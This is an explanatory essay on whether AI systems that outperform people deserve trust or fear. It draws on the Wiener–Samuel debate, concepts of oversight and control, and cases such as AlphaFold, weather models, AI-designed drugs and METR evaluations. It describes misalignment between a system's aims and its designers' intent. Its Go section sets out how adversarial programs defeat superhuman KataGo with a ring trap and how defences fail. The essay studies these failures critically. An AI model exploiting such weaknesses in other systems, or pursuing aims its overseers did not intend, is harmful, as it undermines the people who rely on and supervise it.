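# Is the capacity to do tasks humans cannot a reason to trust or fear AI systems?

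## What the question asks and where it came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do some things that no person can. A chess program examines millions of positions in a second, and a search engine goes through more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Much of what people hope for from these systems depends on such ability, since a machine that only did what people already do well could save them effort but not bring them anything new. The same ability worries people, because work they could not have done themselves is harder to check, correct and stop. Whether it is a reason to trust or fear AI systems is basically a question about evidence. Someone who learns that a machine outperforms people still has to work out what follows for its reliability, for the chance of checking or stopping it, and for what it pursues.

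*TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of the risks that AI poses to whole societies, traces unease about intelligent machines to fiction by Samuel Butler in 1863 and Karel Čapek in 1920, and then to warnings by the computer scientist Alan Turing in 1951. In May 1960, Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* in the journal *Science*. Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher who had written a program that learned to play checkers, replied in the same journal that September, taking the opposing position.

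### The dispute of 1960

Wiener rejected the opinion, which he attributed to the man in the street, that a machine cannot originate anything because it can produce only what people put into it. He also rejected the conclusion that people who held this opinion tended to draw, that a machine must remain under the control of its makers, who can change its course whenever they like.

Wiener's evidence came from checkers. The simplest kind of checkers program gives fixed weights to features of the board, such as pieces won or freedom of movement, and plays the legal move with the highest weighted total. A learning program also goes back over past games and resets the weights to fit the won games better than the lost ones. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, had his program do this by playing against itself. Version A adjusted its weights after every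 move, while version B kept its weights fixed for the whole game. If A won, B took over A's weights; if not, the program changed A's weights arbitrarily and tried again. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of play, learning machines of this sort could beat the people who had programmed them, and so had exceeded a limit of their designers. Four years later, in an interview for U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, he added the qualification that the machine beat its inventor systematically only until the inventor learned a little more about checkers.

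The argument does not depend on any forecast about superhuman minds. Machines are far faster than people and far more precise in the details over a limited range of work, so they can surpass people at a task without surpassing them in intelligence. Wiener thought the brain was much better than machines at the higher areas of logic, and he expected it to stay ahead at some level for a long time.

Wiener then turned from speed to understanding. He granted that people may, in principle, eventually be able to understand any machine they can build. But they may understand how a machine did its work only long after it has finished, when their criticism, though still possible in theory, can no longer change anything. He compared them to a driver who sees a wall and brakes too late to avoid hitting it.

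A working brake also helps only if someone knows when to use it. Wiener illustrated this with a contrast from neurology. A paralysed patient cannot move his muscles, whereas a patient with locomotor ataxia may have good muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because he gets no signal about his position. Wiener's industrial equivalent is a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum output. The owner can shut it down at any time, but he goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

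Wiener concluded that machines of this kind "may be both effective and dangerous". Anyone who starts a process too fast and irrevocable to interrupt had better be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they want "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, read this warning as an early version of what researchers now call the problem of alignment, where alignment means the match between what a system pursues and what the people responsible for it intend. (Wiener's article also has a comparison with slavery and an example about war games, which concern aims more than speed.)

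The argument shows that danger is possible, but not how likely it is. It is strongest for actions that nobody can undo. An owner who could return the bottles at cost would lose little by learning late. The word "understanding" leaves a more serious gap, because people can sometimes judge a result without understanding the method. They can see that a checkers program won, for example, without knowing how it chose its moves. In such cases, they may understand the method late, or never, and come to no harm.

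Samuel's reply appeared on 16 September 1960. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces a passage in which he reasserted the opinion that Wiener had attacked. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by the programmer's rules. It can do nothing until someone tells it how to proceed. In his view, anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is also an illusion. A 1960 press clipping in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* has the headline "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World".

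Even if Samuel was right that machines have no will, this does little to weaken Wiener's argument, because none of its steps requires one. The bottle factory ruins its owner without having a will. The British mathematician I. J. Good answered a similar doubt, that machines cannot be properly motivated because they feel neither pleasure nor pain, by pointing to the behaviour of homing missiles (Good, 1962). Wiener had written in 1952 that the machine's dangers came from "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not from an independent will. Samuel (1981) quotes this passage in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*.

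The claim that a machine produces only what people put into it can be read in two ways. The first is that everything a machine does results from the code, data and learning procedure that people supplied. This is true of Samuel's program and of every system since, but it isn't reassuring, because the bottle factory's owner also supplied the instruction that bankrupted him. The second is that the people who built the machine knew, or could readily have known, what it would do. Only the second reading would support the conclusion that they can always step in, and Samuel's own program already cast doubt on that reading. He had supplied the procedure for finding good weights, but he could not have told the program which weights would beat him.

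Learning systems have since made the second reading hard to defend. Samuel chose which features of the board his program could weigh. Engineers who train a modern neural network choose its general layout, its training data and a measure of success, and an automatic procedure then sets billions of numerical weights that nobody can simply read as rules. Programs that started with only the rules of Go and trained by playing against themselves now play better than any human champion. Their makers specified what counts as winning but left the programs to learn how to win through training, so Samuel's condition that someone must first instruct the machine how to proceed no longer describes them.

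Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and in 1981 he judged Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified" given the good that computers had done. That was fair for the computers of 1981, which, as Samuel observed, people used mainly to store and process information, but it has no bearing on an argument about machines that act on the world faster than anyone can respond.

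### Four ways of exceeding people

Wiener wrote mostly about speed, but machines can exceed people in other respects, and each makes supervision difficult in a different way. A beyond-human task is one that no person can do at the speed, scale, accuracy or level of difficulty that a machine can.

Some tasks are beyond humans only because they must be done so quickly. A program that trades shares within thousandths of a second may do only what a trader could do or check in an afternoon, but the trader doesn't have that much time. People can set limits for the program in advance, or they can slow it down and lose some or all of the gain.

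When a task is beyond humans because of its scale, anyone could do each piece of it but no one could do it all. Suppose a program decides a million benefit claims and gets one in ten thousand wrong. An inspector who rereads a random thousand has about a 90 per cent chance of finding no mistakes, even though mistakes have affected a hundred claimants.

When a machine is more accurate than people, a human second opinion, the check people turn to most readily, becomes less useful. Suppose a doctor misreads 5 per cent of scans and a machine 1 per cent, each scan poses a yes-or-no question, and the two err independently. When they disagree, the machine is wrong only about one time in six. A doctor who overruled it at every disagreement would usually replace a right answer with a wrong one, but in the remaining cases the patient needs the doctor's correction.

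Other tasks are too difficult for people, however much time and care they take. The strongest chess programs beat every human champion, and a champion may not see the point of one of their moves until later in the game. Anyone can see who won when a chess game ends, but advice on how to run an economy takes years to judge, if it can be judged at all.

Many systems exceed people in more than one of these ways, so a remedy for one may not address the others. Slowing down the share-trading program lets its supervisors control it again, but the champion still wouldn't understand the chess program's moves if it played more slowly.

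### Trust, reliance, oversight and control

The definition of trust that AI researchers most often borrow comes from management studies. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", on the expectation that the other will do something that matters to the first, and "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". The last condition makes the definition well suited to tasks humans cannot do, where monitoring tends to be weak. Mayer and colleagues had self-directed work teams in mind. They wrote that trust must take the place of supervision when managers can no longer observe employees directly.

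They also limited the definition to trustees whom the trusting party sees as acting with volition, and Samuel would have denied that any machine qualifies. But the rest of the definition can still apply to machines, because a machine can act as its makers intended, or fail to, whether or not it has a will. To trust a machine is to be willing to risk harm from it because one expects it to perform well and to act as intended.

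Reliance is acting on a system's output, or leaving a task to it, whatever one believes about the system. Reliance and trust often go together, but Mayer and colleagues write that people can cooperate without trust when someone else will punish the other party for cheating, when nothing important is at stake, or when there is no alternative. A traveller who lets an automatic gate read her passport because the staffed desk is closed relies on the gate but may not trust it. The number of people who use a system is therefore poor evidence of how many trust it. Someone can also be predictable without being trusted. If a manager always punishes whoever brings him bad news, his staff will keep it from him.

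Oversight is people's ability to see what a system does and judge whether it is right. Control is their ability to change or stop what it does in time to matter. In Wiener's examples, a person has one without the other. The owner of the bottle factory has a working switch but lacks oversight, because he does not know that he should use it. The driver in front of the wall knows what is wrong but lacks control.

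All of this leaves open when trust is warranted, and the question is about that rather than what people happen to feel. According to *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), Lee and See, who proposed a widely cited model of trust in automation, call people's trust well calibrated when it matches what a system can really do.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

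In Mayer and colleagues' model, people trust someone based on that person's ability (competence in a given domain), benevolence (goodwill towards the person trusting them) and integrity (adherence to principles the trusting person accepts). Trust is high when all three seem high, and a shortfall in any of them can weaken it.

*AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), a paper on AI assistance for people who apply for public benefits, notes that researchers have applied the three grounds to technology on the premise that people attribute human qualities to it. That premise explains why people judge machines in these terms, but does not show that they are right to. Still, the second and third grounds, benevolence and integrity, have counterparts that do not require a machine to have feelings. We can ask whether the system's goals serve the people it affects, including in cases its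 instructions do not cover, and whether it follows the rules people have set for it, including when breaking them would improve its score. Both questions concern alignment. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, a 2024 conference paper listed in the bibliography of the review *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), makes the same division in its subtitle, "Justified Trust As a Function of Competence and Alignment".

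Beyond-human performance is direct evidence only of ability. Suppose one bottle factory runs a program that maximises output, and another runs a program that does so only up to the number of bottles customers have ordered. While demand exceeds capacity, both factories produce the same number of bottles at the same speed. However far that output exceeds what glassblowers could manage, an owner can't tell from it which program he has until demand falls below capacity. Performance is also evidence of ability only in the domain where it was shown. Even within checkers, the version of Samuel's program that learned by adjusting its weights played a good middle game but remained weak in openings and endings.

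A system's performance can include good conduct. If it has kept to its rules through thousands of jobs in which it could have gained by breaking them, that record is surely some evidence of its integrity. That evidence doesn't depend on the system's capability, since a mediocre system with the same record would provide just as much. A more capable system may better understand what people want from it, but it could still act against their wishes, as a swindler can understand what his victims want and cheat them anyway.

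Ability also matters indirectly, because it makes the other two grounds, aims and rule-keeping, more important. Someone who watches every step of a clumsy assistant's work depends little on the assistant's goodwill. When the work is too advanced for that person to supervise, they have to rely on the assistant's aims and rule-keeping instead.

### The two arguments

Stated loosely, the arguments for trust and for fear both go straight from a system's capability (what it can do when people give it the task and the means) to a conclusion about how to treat it. Each argument needs several more premises. The argument for trust is as follows.

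T1. Some beyond-human tasks bring gains that people cannot get from any alternative without the machine.

T2. A system that has outperformed people at such a task will keep doing so in the cases where people intend to use it.

T3. People can establish that its results are right, or find out soon enough that they are wrong, without being able to do the task themselves.

T4. The people responsible can correct or stop the system in time when something goes wrong.

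T5. The system pursues what those people intend.

T6. Therefore people have reason to trust the system, and more reason the further it exceeds them.

The argument for fear also depends on a system's power, meaning what it can change in the world with the access that people have granted it or that it has gained.

F1. A system that does beyond-human tasks works in ways that people cannot follow or judge in time.

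F2. What people cannot follow or judge in time, they cannot correct or stop in time.

F3. What the system pursues may differ from what people intend, and good performance does not reveal the difference.

F4. The more capable and powerful the system is, the more harm such a difference can do, up to an irreversible catastrophe.

F5. The gains from the task do not make up for that risk.

F6. Therefore people have reason to fear the system, and more reason the further it exceeds them.

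Wiener supplied F1 and F2, and his bottle factory is a small example of F3. Samuel's reply in effect denies F3, since he holds that a machine has no intentions except its programmer's and whatever follows from them. T3 conflicts with F1, T4 with F2, and T5 with F3. A premise may hold for one system and not for another. F5, for example, is absurd for a program that plays checkers but may be true of one that runs a power grid.

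The premises of the argument for trust can also partly substitute for one another. Someone who can verify every result before acting on it has less need to know the system's aims, and good grounds for confidence in those aims reduce the need to verify. The argument is weakest in the last clause of T6. Greater capability makes T1 and T2 easier to believe, but it may also make T3 and T4 harder to satisfy, in which case a more capable system could deserve less trust.

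## What machines do that people cannot, and what it is worth

The argument for trust starts from T1, the premise that some tasks beyond human ability bring gains people cannot get without the machine. To test T1, we have to estimate the machine's net gain, which is the expected value of using it minus the value of the best alternative without it.

Suppose a machine succeeds 90 per cent of the time, each success is worth 100 and each failure loses 200. Its expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70. If people can do nothing about the problem, and doing nothing is worth 0, the net gain is 70 and the machine is worth using. If people already reliably achieve 80, the net gain is −10 and they should keep doing the work themselves, even though the machine would do better nine times out of ten.

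The alternative also determines how reliable the machine has to be. At a success rate of p, the machine's expected value is 300p − 200, which exceeds 0 when p is above two-thirds and exceeds 80 only when p is above about 93 per cent. So people with no alternative can have good reason to rely on a machine that fails almost a third of the time. Their lack of an alternative doesn't make the machine more trustworthy, since it fails just as often either way.

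The result also depends on whether people can catch failures and how much harm each failure does. If people can recognise each failure before acting on it, failures do no harm and the expected value rises to 90. The machine then beats people who achieve 80, as long as checking reduces that value by less than 10. If a failure does 900 in harm instead of 200, the expected value falls to 0, and there is no net gain even on tasks people cannot do.

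### Protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and biologists need the shape to work out what the protein does. Finding a single structure by experiment could take several years and hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Google DeepMind, which developed the prediction program AlphaFold. A laboratory has to produce enough of the protein, purify it and find the right conditions for the experiment, and any of these steps can fail. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* reports that only 35 per cent of human proteins had an entry in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of structures, and many of those entries covered only a fragment.

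Researchers had also tried to compute structures, either by simulating the physics or by comparing related proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, written by the program's developers, describes both approaches as falling far short of experimental accuracy. AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, is a neural network that predicts a protein's structure in minutes from its sequence, related sequences and known structures. Amino acids that have changed together during evolution are often close to each other in the folded protein, so the network looks for such pairs and uses them to work out the shape.

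The confirmation came from CASP, a blind test held every two years since 1994. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, the organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose structures experimenters are still solving or have solved but not yet released, so nobody can look up the answers. Competing groups have three weeks to send in predictions, and the targets are harder on average than a structure picked at random from the archive. The difficult proteins had remained intractable until 2016, according to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*. *Structural Models for Roseolovirus U20 And U21* recounts that in 2020 AlphaFold 2 far outperformed both the other programs and the groups that added human judgement, and that some of its predictions had errors close to those expected from experiments.

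The net gain from predicting a protein's structure is close to nothing where a good experimental structure already exists, and largest where every experiment has failed. A wrong prediction usually does little harm, because biologists can test it before they rely on it.

Google DeepMind (2025) counts more than 35,000 papers that cite AlphaFold and more than 200,000 that used elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods. Cyril Zipfel's laboratory in Zurich combined AlphaFold with genome comparisons to study how plants perceive changes in their environment, which may help breeders develop hardier crops. John McGeehan, a former director of the Centre for Enzyme Innovation, said that AlphaFold did in a weekend what had taken his group months and years. But DeepMind chose these testimonials, and citations show that researchers used AlphaFold but not whether it improved their research. The Innovation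 Growth Lab independently analyzed AlphaFold 2's effect on publications, new experimental structures and applied research, and called its findings "not conclusive".

### Weather forecasts

In weather forecasting, the best alternative to the new AI systems is an older kind of computer program that simulates the physics of the atmosphere. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has long run such a program. On 25 February 2025 it put the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which learns from records of past weather, into operation alongside it. ECMWF (2025) reported that AIFS outperformed physics-based models by up to 20 per cent on many measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. In July, ECMWF added a version that produces a range of possible outcomes.

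The 20 per cent is a best case. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) gives a more typical figure, with machine-learning errors 5 to 15 per cent lower than the physics-based program's for most variables. ECMWF was evaluating its own system, but anyone can check a forecast against the actual weather within days. According to feedback in ECMWF's newsletter, machine learning was also better on many measures, and its forecasts changed less from one run to the next.

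The older, physics-based program is still needed. When the July version of the learned model came out, it used a 31 km grid, while its physics-based counterpart used a 9 km grid. ECMWF called the physics-based model indispensable for fine detail and for processes that link the atmosphere to the rest of the Earth system. Physics has also improved the learned model. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that constraints that keep the model's outputs physically consistent made its rain forecasts substantially better.

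ECMWF runs both systems, so forecasters can fall back on the older one where AIFS does badly, which makes a failure less harmful. The value of the smaller errors is harder to estimate. A forecast helps a farmer or a coastal town only if it changes what they do, so a 10 per cent smaller error need not mean a 10 per cent smaller loss.

### Drugs

Zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, is closer to approval than any other drug described as AI-designed. The Japanese company Takeda bought it from Nimbus Therapeutics for $4 billion. Patients already had other pills, such as apremilast, but injections had been the main way to get clear or almost clear skin. Takeda tested zasocitinib in two randomised trials with 693 and 1,108 patients. It reports that after 16 weeks, 71 and 69 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 32 and 30 per cent on apremilast and 11 and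 13 per cent on placebo.

In the first trial, zasocitinib beat the placebo by 60 percentage points and apremilast by 39, so the benefit for a patient who could have taken apremilast is 39 points. In a separate trial, over 35 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, more than 2.5 times the rate on Sotyktu, another pill, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. But Takeda (2026) recorded serious adverse events in 3.0 per cent of patients on zasocitinib, compared with 1.5 per cent on apremilast and under 1 per cent on placebo. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects to decide on the drug in the first quarter of 2027.

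How much of this is due to AI is disputed. According to Extrapolations, the team used a physics-based platform from the software company Schrödinger to find and refine the molecule. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, a secondary source, reports that Nimbus combined simulation with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds, and that its head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". Even if everyone agreed on the label, no trial of the drug could measure the net gain from the software. The trials compare one drug with another, whereas that gain depends on what chemists would have found without the software, and how much later.

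Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease with high mortality that scars the lungs. Several promising drug targets for the disease had already failed. The drug's developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose a new target, a protein called TNIK, and to generate the molecule that blocks it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that going from target to preclinical candidate took about 18 months. Singh (2026), in *AI in drug discovery*, estimates that traditional methods would have taken three to four years.

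An early trial in 78 healthy volunteers showed that people could tolerate the drug. The review *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that in the next trial, patients who took 60 mg a day gained an average of 98.4 mL of forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath) over 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20.3 mL. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports similar rates of adverse events in all groups. But the trial had only 71 patients, split among several doses and a placebo. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced a phase III trial in July. According to AIAIAI.FYI, it will have about 320 patients, and the main results are due in October 2029.

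By October 2026 the FDA had not approved any AI-discovered drug. China has conditionally approved Mprosevir, a COVID-19 treatment that Global Times' *China’s first AI-assisted innovative drug approved for marketing* describes as AI-assisted. An older laboratory technique first reduced a library of 49 billion compounds to just over a hundred candidates. An AI model then narrowed these to nine within days, and six of them showed superior activity in tests. Chemists could have tested all hundred or so by hand, so at that stage the model saved labour and time.

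### Delivered and promised benefits

A benefit counts as delivered once someone has measured it in use against what people had before, and as promised while it still depends on steps nobody has completed. Biologists already have the structures, for example, but most of the treatments that might follow from them are still only promised. The distinction matters because a large gain at one step can lead to a much smaller gain in the final product.

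In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured this shrinkage in software. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, through three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. They could not assign the tools at random, so they matched each developer who adopted one with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

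| Measure of output | Increase after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the human work that remains, such as reviewing the code and preparing it for release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, where 0 would mean that neither can replace the other. As an illustration, suppose that code X and human review H count equally in one stage of production, so that output is Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). If X and H both start at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21 per cent. Even unlimited code raises it by only 26 per cent, because review stays the same.

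In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose to varying degrees from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which may have gained more, and its figures may not apply to other fields.

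Drug development has a similar bottleneck, since AI can speed up the search for a molecule but patients still have to take it for months or years before anyone knows whether it works. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that AI-discovered drugs have tended to do better than others in phase 1, which mainly tests safety, but the advantage may not last in later trials. One candidate for the nerve disease ALS, from Verge Genomics, failed to get beyond an early trial. The search can also go wrong. *AI models for drug design fail in physics* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that University of Basel researchers found that AI programs for predicting how drugs bind to proteins often fail on new proteins, which are the ones of most interest for new drugs.

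The largest promises come mostly from the companies that would profit from them. Google DeepMind suggests that the time AlphaFold saves could go into research on society's biggest medical and environmental problems. AlphaFold does save time, but at one step of the research. Proffitt (2026) writes in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* that Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters rentosertib would be the first and only drug of its kind if it outperformed the standard treatment and modified the disease. The phase III trial has to settle whether it does both.

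There is even less evidence for promises of longer lives, which some economic models value very highly. Insilico bases its platform on the biology of ageing, and pulmonary fibrosis mostly affects older people, but better breathing over twelve weeks in patients with one disease is not evidence that people will live longer.

Investors have put a lot of money into such promises. Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to discover drugs, has raised at least $7.7 billion without testing a drug in people or even naming its candidates, according to BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight*. Drug companies seem more cautious. Singh reports that in several partnerships announced at more than $5 billion, the upfront payment was 2 per cent, with the rest due only if the drugs succeed. Such terms are common in the industry, so they show ordinary caution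 about unproven drugs more than special doubt about AI.

### The cost of refusing, and who pays for failure

People also lose something when they refuse a machine. In the worked example, people who can do nothing themselves give up 70 on average each time they turn the machine away. If the problem gets worse on its own, so that leaving it alone is worth −50, they give up 120. This loss is easy to overlook because people who went without a benefit may never find out, whereas those harmed by a machine's failure can complain.

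However, waiting for a test is different from refusing for good, and it often does less harm than it seems. According to FDA figures, which AIAIAI.FYI reproduces, about 70 per cent of drugs move on from phase 1, 33 per cent from phase 2 and 25 to 30 per cent from phase 3. At those rates, only about six in a hundred get through all three. For most untested drugs, patients therefore lose little by waiting, and they avoid some harm. Waiting does more harm when people have already confirmed that the machine works, as with the weather forecasts.

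Expected value also adds up gains and losses without regard to who gets them. A patient who takes zasocitinib gets both the clearer skin and the risk of side effects, and can weigh one against the other. By contrast, Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* describes a study of about 160,000 software developers in which the less experienced used AI most, but the experienced got the productivity gains.

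The harm may also fall on people who had no say. Suppose the owner of the machine in the worked example keeps the full 100 from each success but pays only 50 of the 200 that a failure costs, while outsiders pay the other 150. The machine is then worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85 to the owner and −0.1 × 150 = −15 to everyone else, or 70 in total. If people doing the work would yield a steady 80, the owner would still choose the machine, although it is worth 10 less overall. A company's decision to use a machine is therefore weak evidence that the machine is worth using, unless the company pays for all the harm.

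## Does a record of outperforming people justify relying on a system?

The usual evidence for T2, the premise that a system will keep outperforming people once they rely on it, is the system's track record. An argument that this record justifies relying on the system needs three premises.

R1. The system has done better than people on cases where someone measured both.

R2. The cases in which people intend to use it resemble the measured ones.

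R3. When it fails, its failures are no worse than those of the people it replaces.

R4. Therefore people have reason to rely on it.

People choose surgeons and pilots by their track records, and judging an AI system in much the same way doesn't require anyone to understand how it works. That makes the approach attractive for tasks beyond human ability, where such understanding is often missing.

### What a record measures

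METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is a record of this kind. METR, a research organisation, tests AI systems on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and pays skilled professionals to do most of the same tasks while it times them. For each system, it then fits a curve that gives the chance of success at each task length, measured by the time a human expert needs, not the time the system takes. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the system should succeed half the time, and the 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it should succeed four times in five.

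In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a 50 per cent horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026), which relies on a post by Ethan Mollick, gives the 80 per cent horizon as 3 hours and 6 minutes. So someone who needs the model to succeed 80 per cent of the time can give it tasks at most a fifth as long as someone who accepts a 50 per cent success rate.

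An 80 per cent success rate is still too low for much of the work people would like to hand over. METR gives no 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. We can make a rough extrapolation instead. If the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time the task length doubles, and they are 1 to 1 at 16 hours and 4 to 1 at about 3 hours, they reach 99 to 1 at about four minutes. A 50 per cent horizon is therefore a poor guide to the length of task a system can do dependably.

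The gap between what AI systems can sometimes do and what they can do reliably may grow. For software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026 AI systems will succeed half the time on tasks that would take a person years to decades, but 90 per cent of the time only on tasks that would take hours or days. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gives even odds that by 2030 some model will succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that would take a person eight hours.

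Even R1 depends on which cases someone chose to measure. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks and new testing software, GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. Most of the new estimates stayed within the old margins of error, which were wide. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they are self-contained and a program can score them. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged the work as a whole instead of by an automatic test.

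### How superhuman Go programs lost

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and each other's stones. KataGo, a free program, plays it far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary repeatedly played a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network about any position but had no access to the weights, and during a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

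Training the team's first adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead, by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the outcome, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

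So they trained another adversary against the repaired version. This one gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting much stronger than the best human players. KataGo did better when it looked further ahead, but it still lost 72 per cent of 50 games at a setting that takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

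The adversary is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning stayed above 99 per cent for most of a losing game, often until one move before it lost the ring. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90 per cent of the time.

This poses a difficulty for R2, because KataGo's record was excellent. Go enthusiasts and professionals had played against the program and analysed games with it since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the flaw. Few AI systems have had such long and expert public use, yet that use did not reveal a mistake that a novice can easily learn to avoid.

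Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to repair the flaw. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to add ring positions to the program's training. The old adversary stopped winning, but after more training, with 8 per cent of the computing power spent on the defence, it won 92 per cent of its games. The second was to have attacker and defender take turns to improve over nine rounds. The final defender beat the earlier attackers, but a new one, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, won 81 per cent of its games. The attacker's win rate fell to 4 per cent when the defender searched eight times as many positions. The third was to build a Go program on a different kind of neural network, in case the design of KataGo's network was to blame. This program lost 78 per cent of its games to a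 ring attack.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays opponents of similar strength and method may never encounter certain positions. They also found that blocking any one fixed attack takes little compute, and think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe. Researchers are getting faster at finding such attacks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches directly for game situations in which a trained program fails, without first training an adversary.

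### Average and worst cases

KataGo beats every human champion but loses to an opponent that amateurs beat. Its wins over champions reflect its average-case performance, which weights each situation by how often it comes up, while its losses to the weaker opponent reflect its worst-case performance, which is how it does in the situation that suits it least.

A good record can hide a weakness that rarely comes up. Suppose KataGo loses 97 per cent of the games in which an opponent builds the ring trap and 0.1 per cent of all others. If the trap comes up in a fraction q of games, KataGo's overall loss rate is 0.97q + 0.001(1 − q). When q is one in 100,000, the trap adds about one loss in 100,000 games, which nobody would notice. An opponent who knows the trap can bring q close to 1, which raises the loss rate to nearly 97 per cent. The program is the same, but its record is evidence only about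 the earlier mix of games.

How much this matters depends on who can change the mix of cases. Nobody chooses the weather to exploit weaknesses in ECMWF's forecasting system, so its past record is a fairly good guide, at least until there is weather unlike any before. A program that screens payments for fraud faces people who profit from every weakness they find. Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues expected Go to be one of the easier settings in which to prevent failures caused by an attacker, because the attacker has few legal moves to choose from and the programs play so much better than people. As they point out, image classifiers and language models also fail badly on inputs designed to fool them, so their view seems better supported.

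### How many clean trials are enough

Even when the future resembles the past, R3 requires knowing something about failures that may not be in the record yet. Two papers from 1993 show how little we can learn about such failures from a record that contains none. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start with a system that fails on each use with the same probability p. The chance of at least one failure in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of none is (1 − p)ⁿ.

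After n trials without a failure, we can set an upper limit on p, the chance of failure on each trial. The usual convention is to rule out any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5 per cent of the time. The limit is then the p for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

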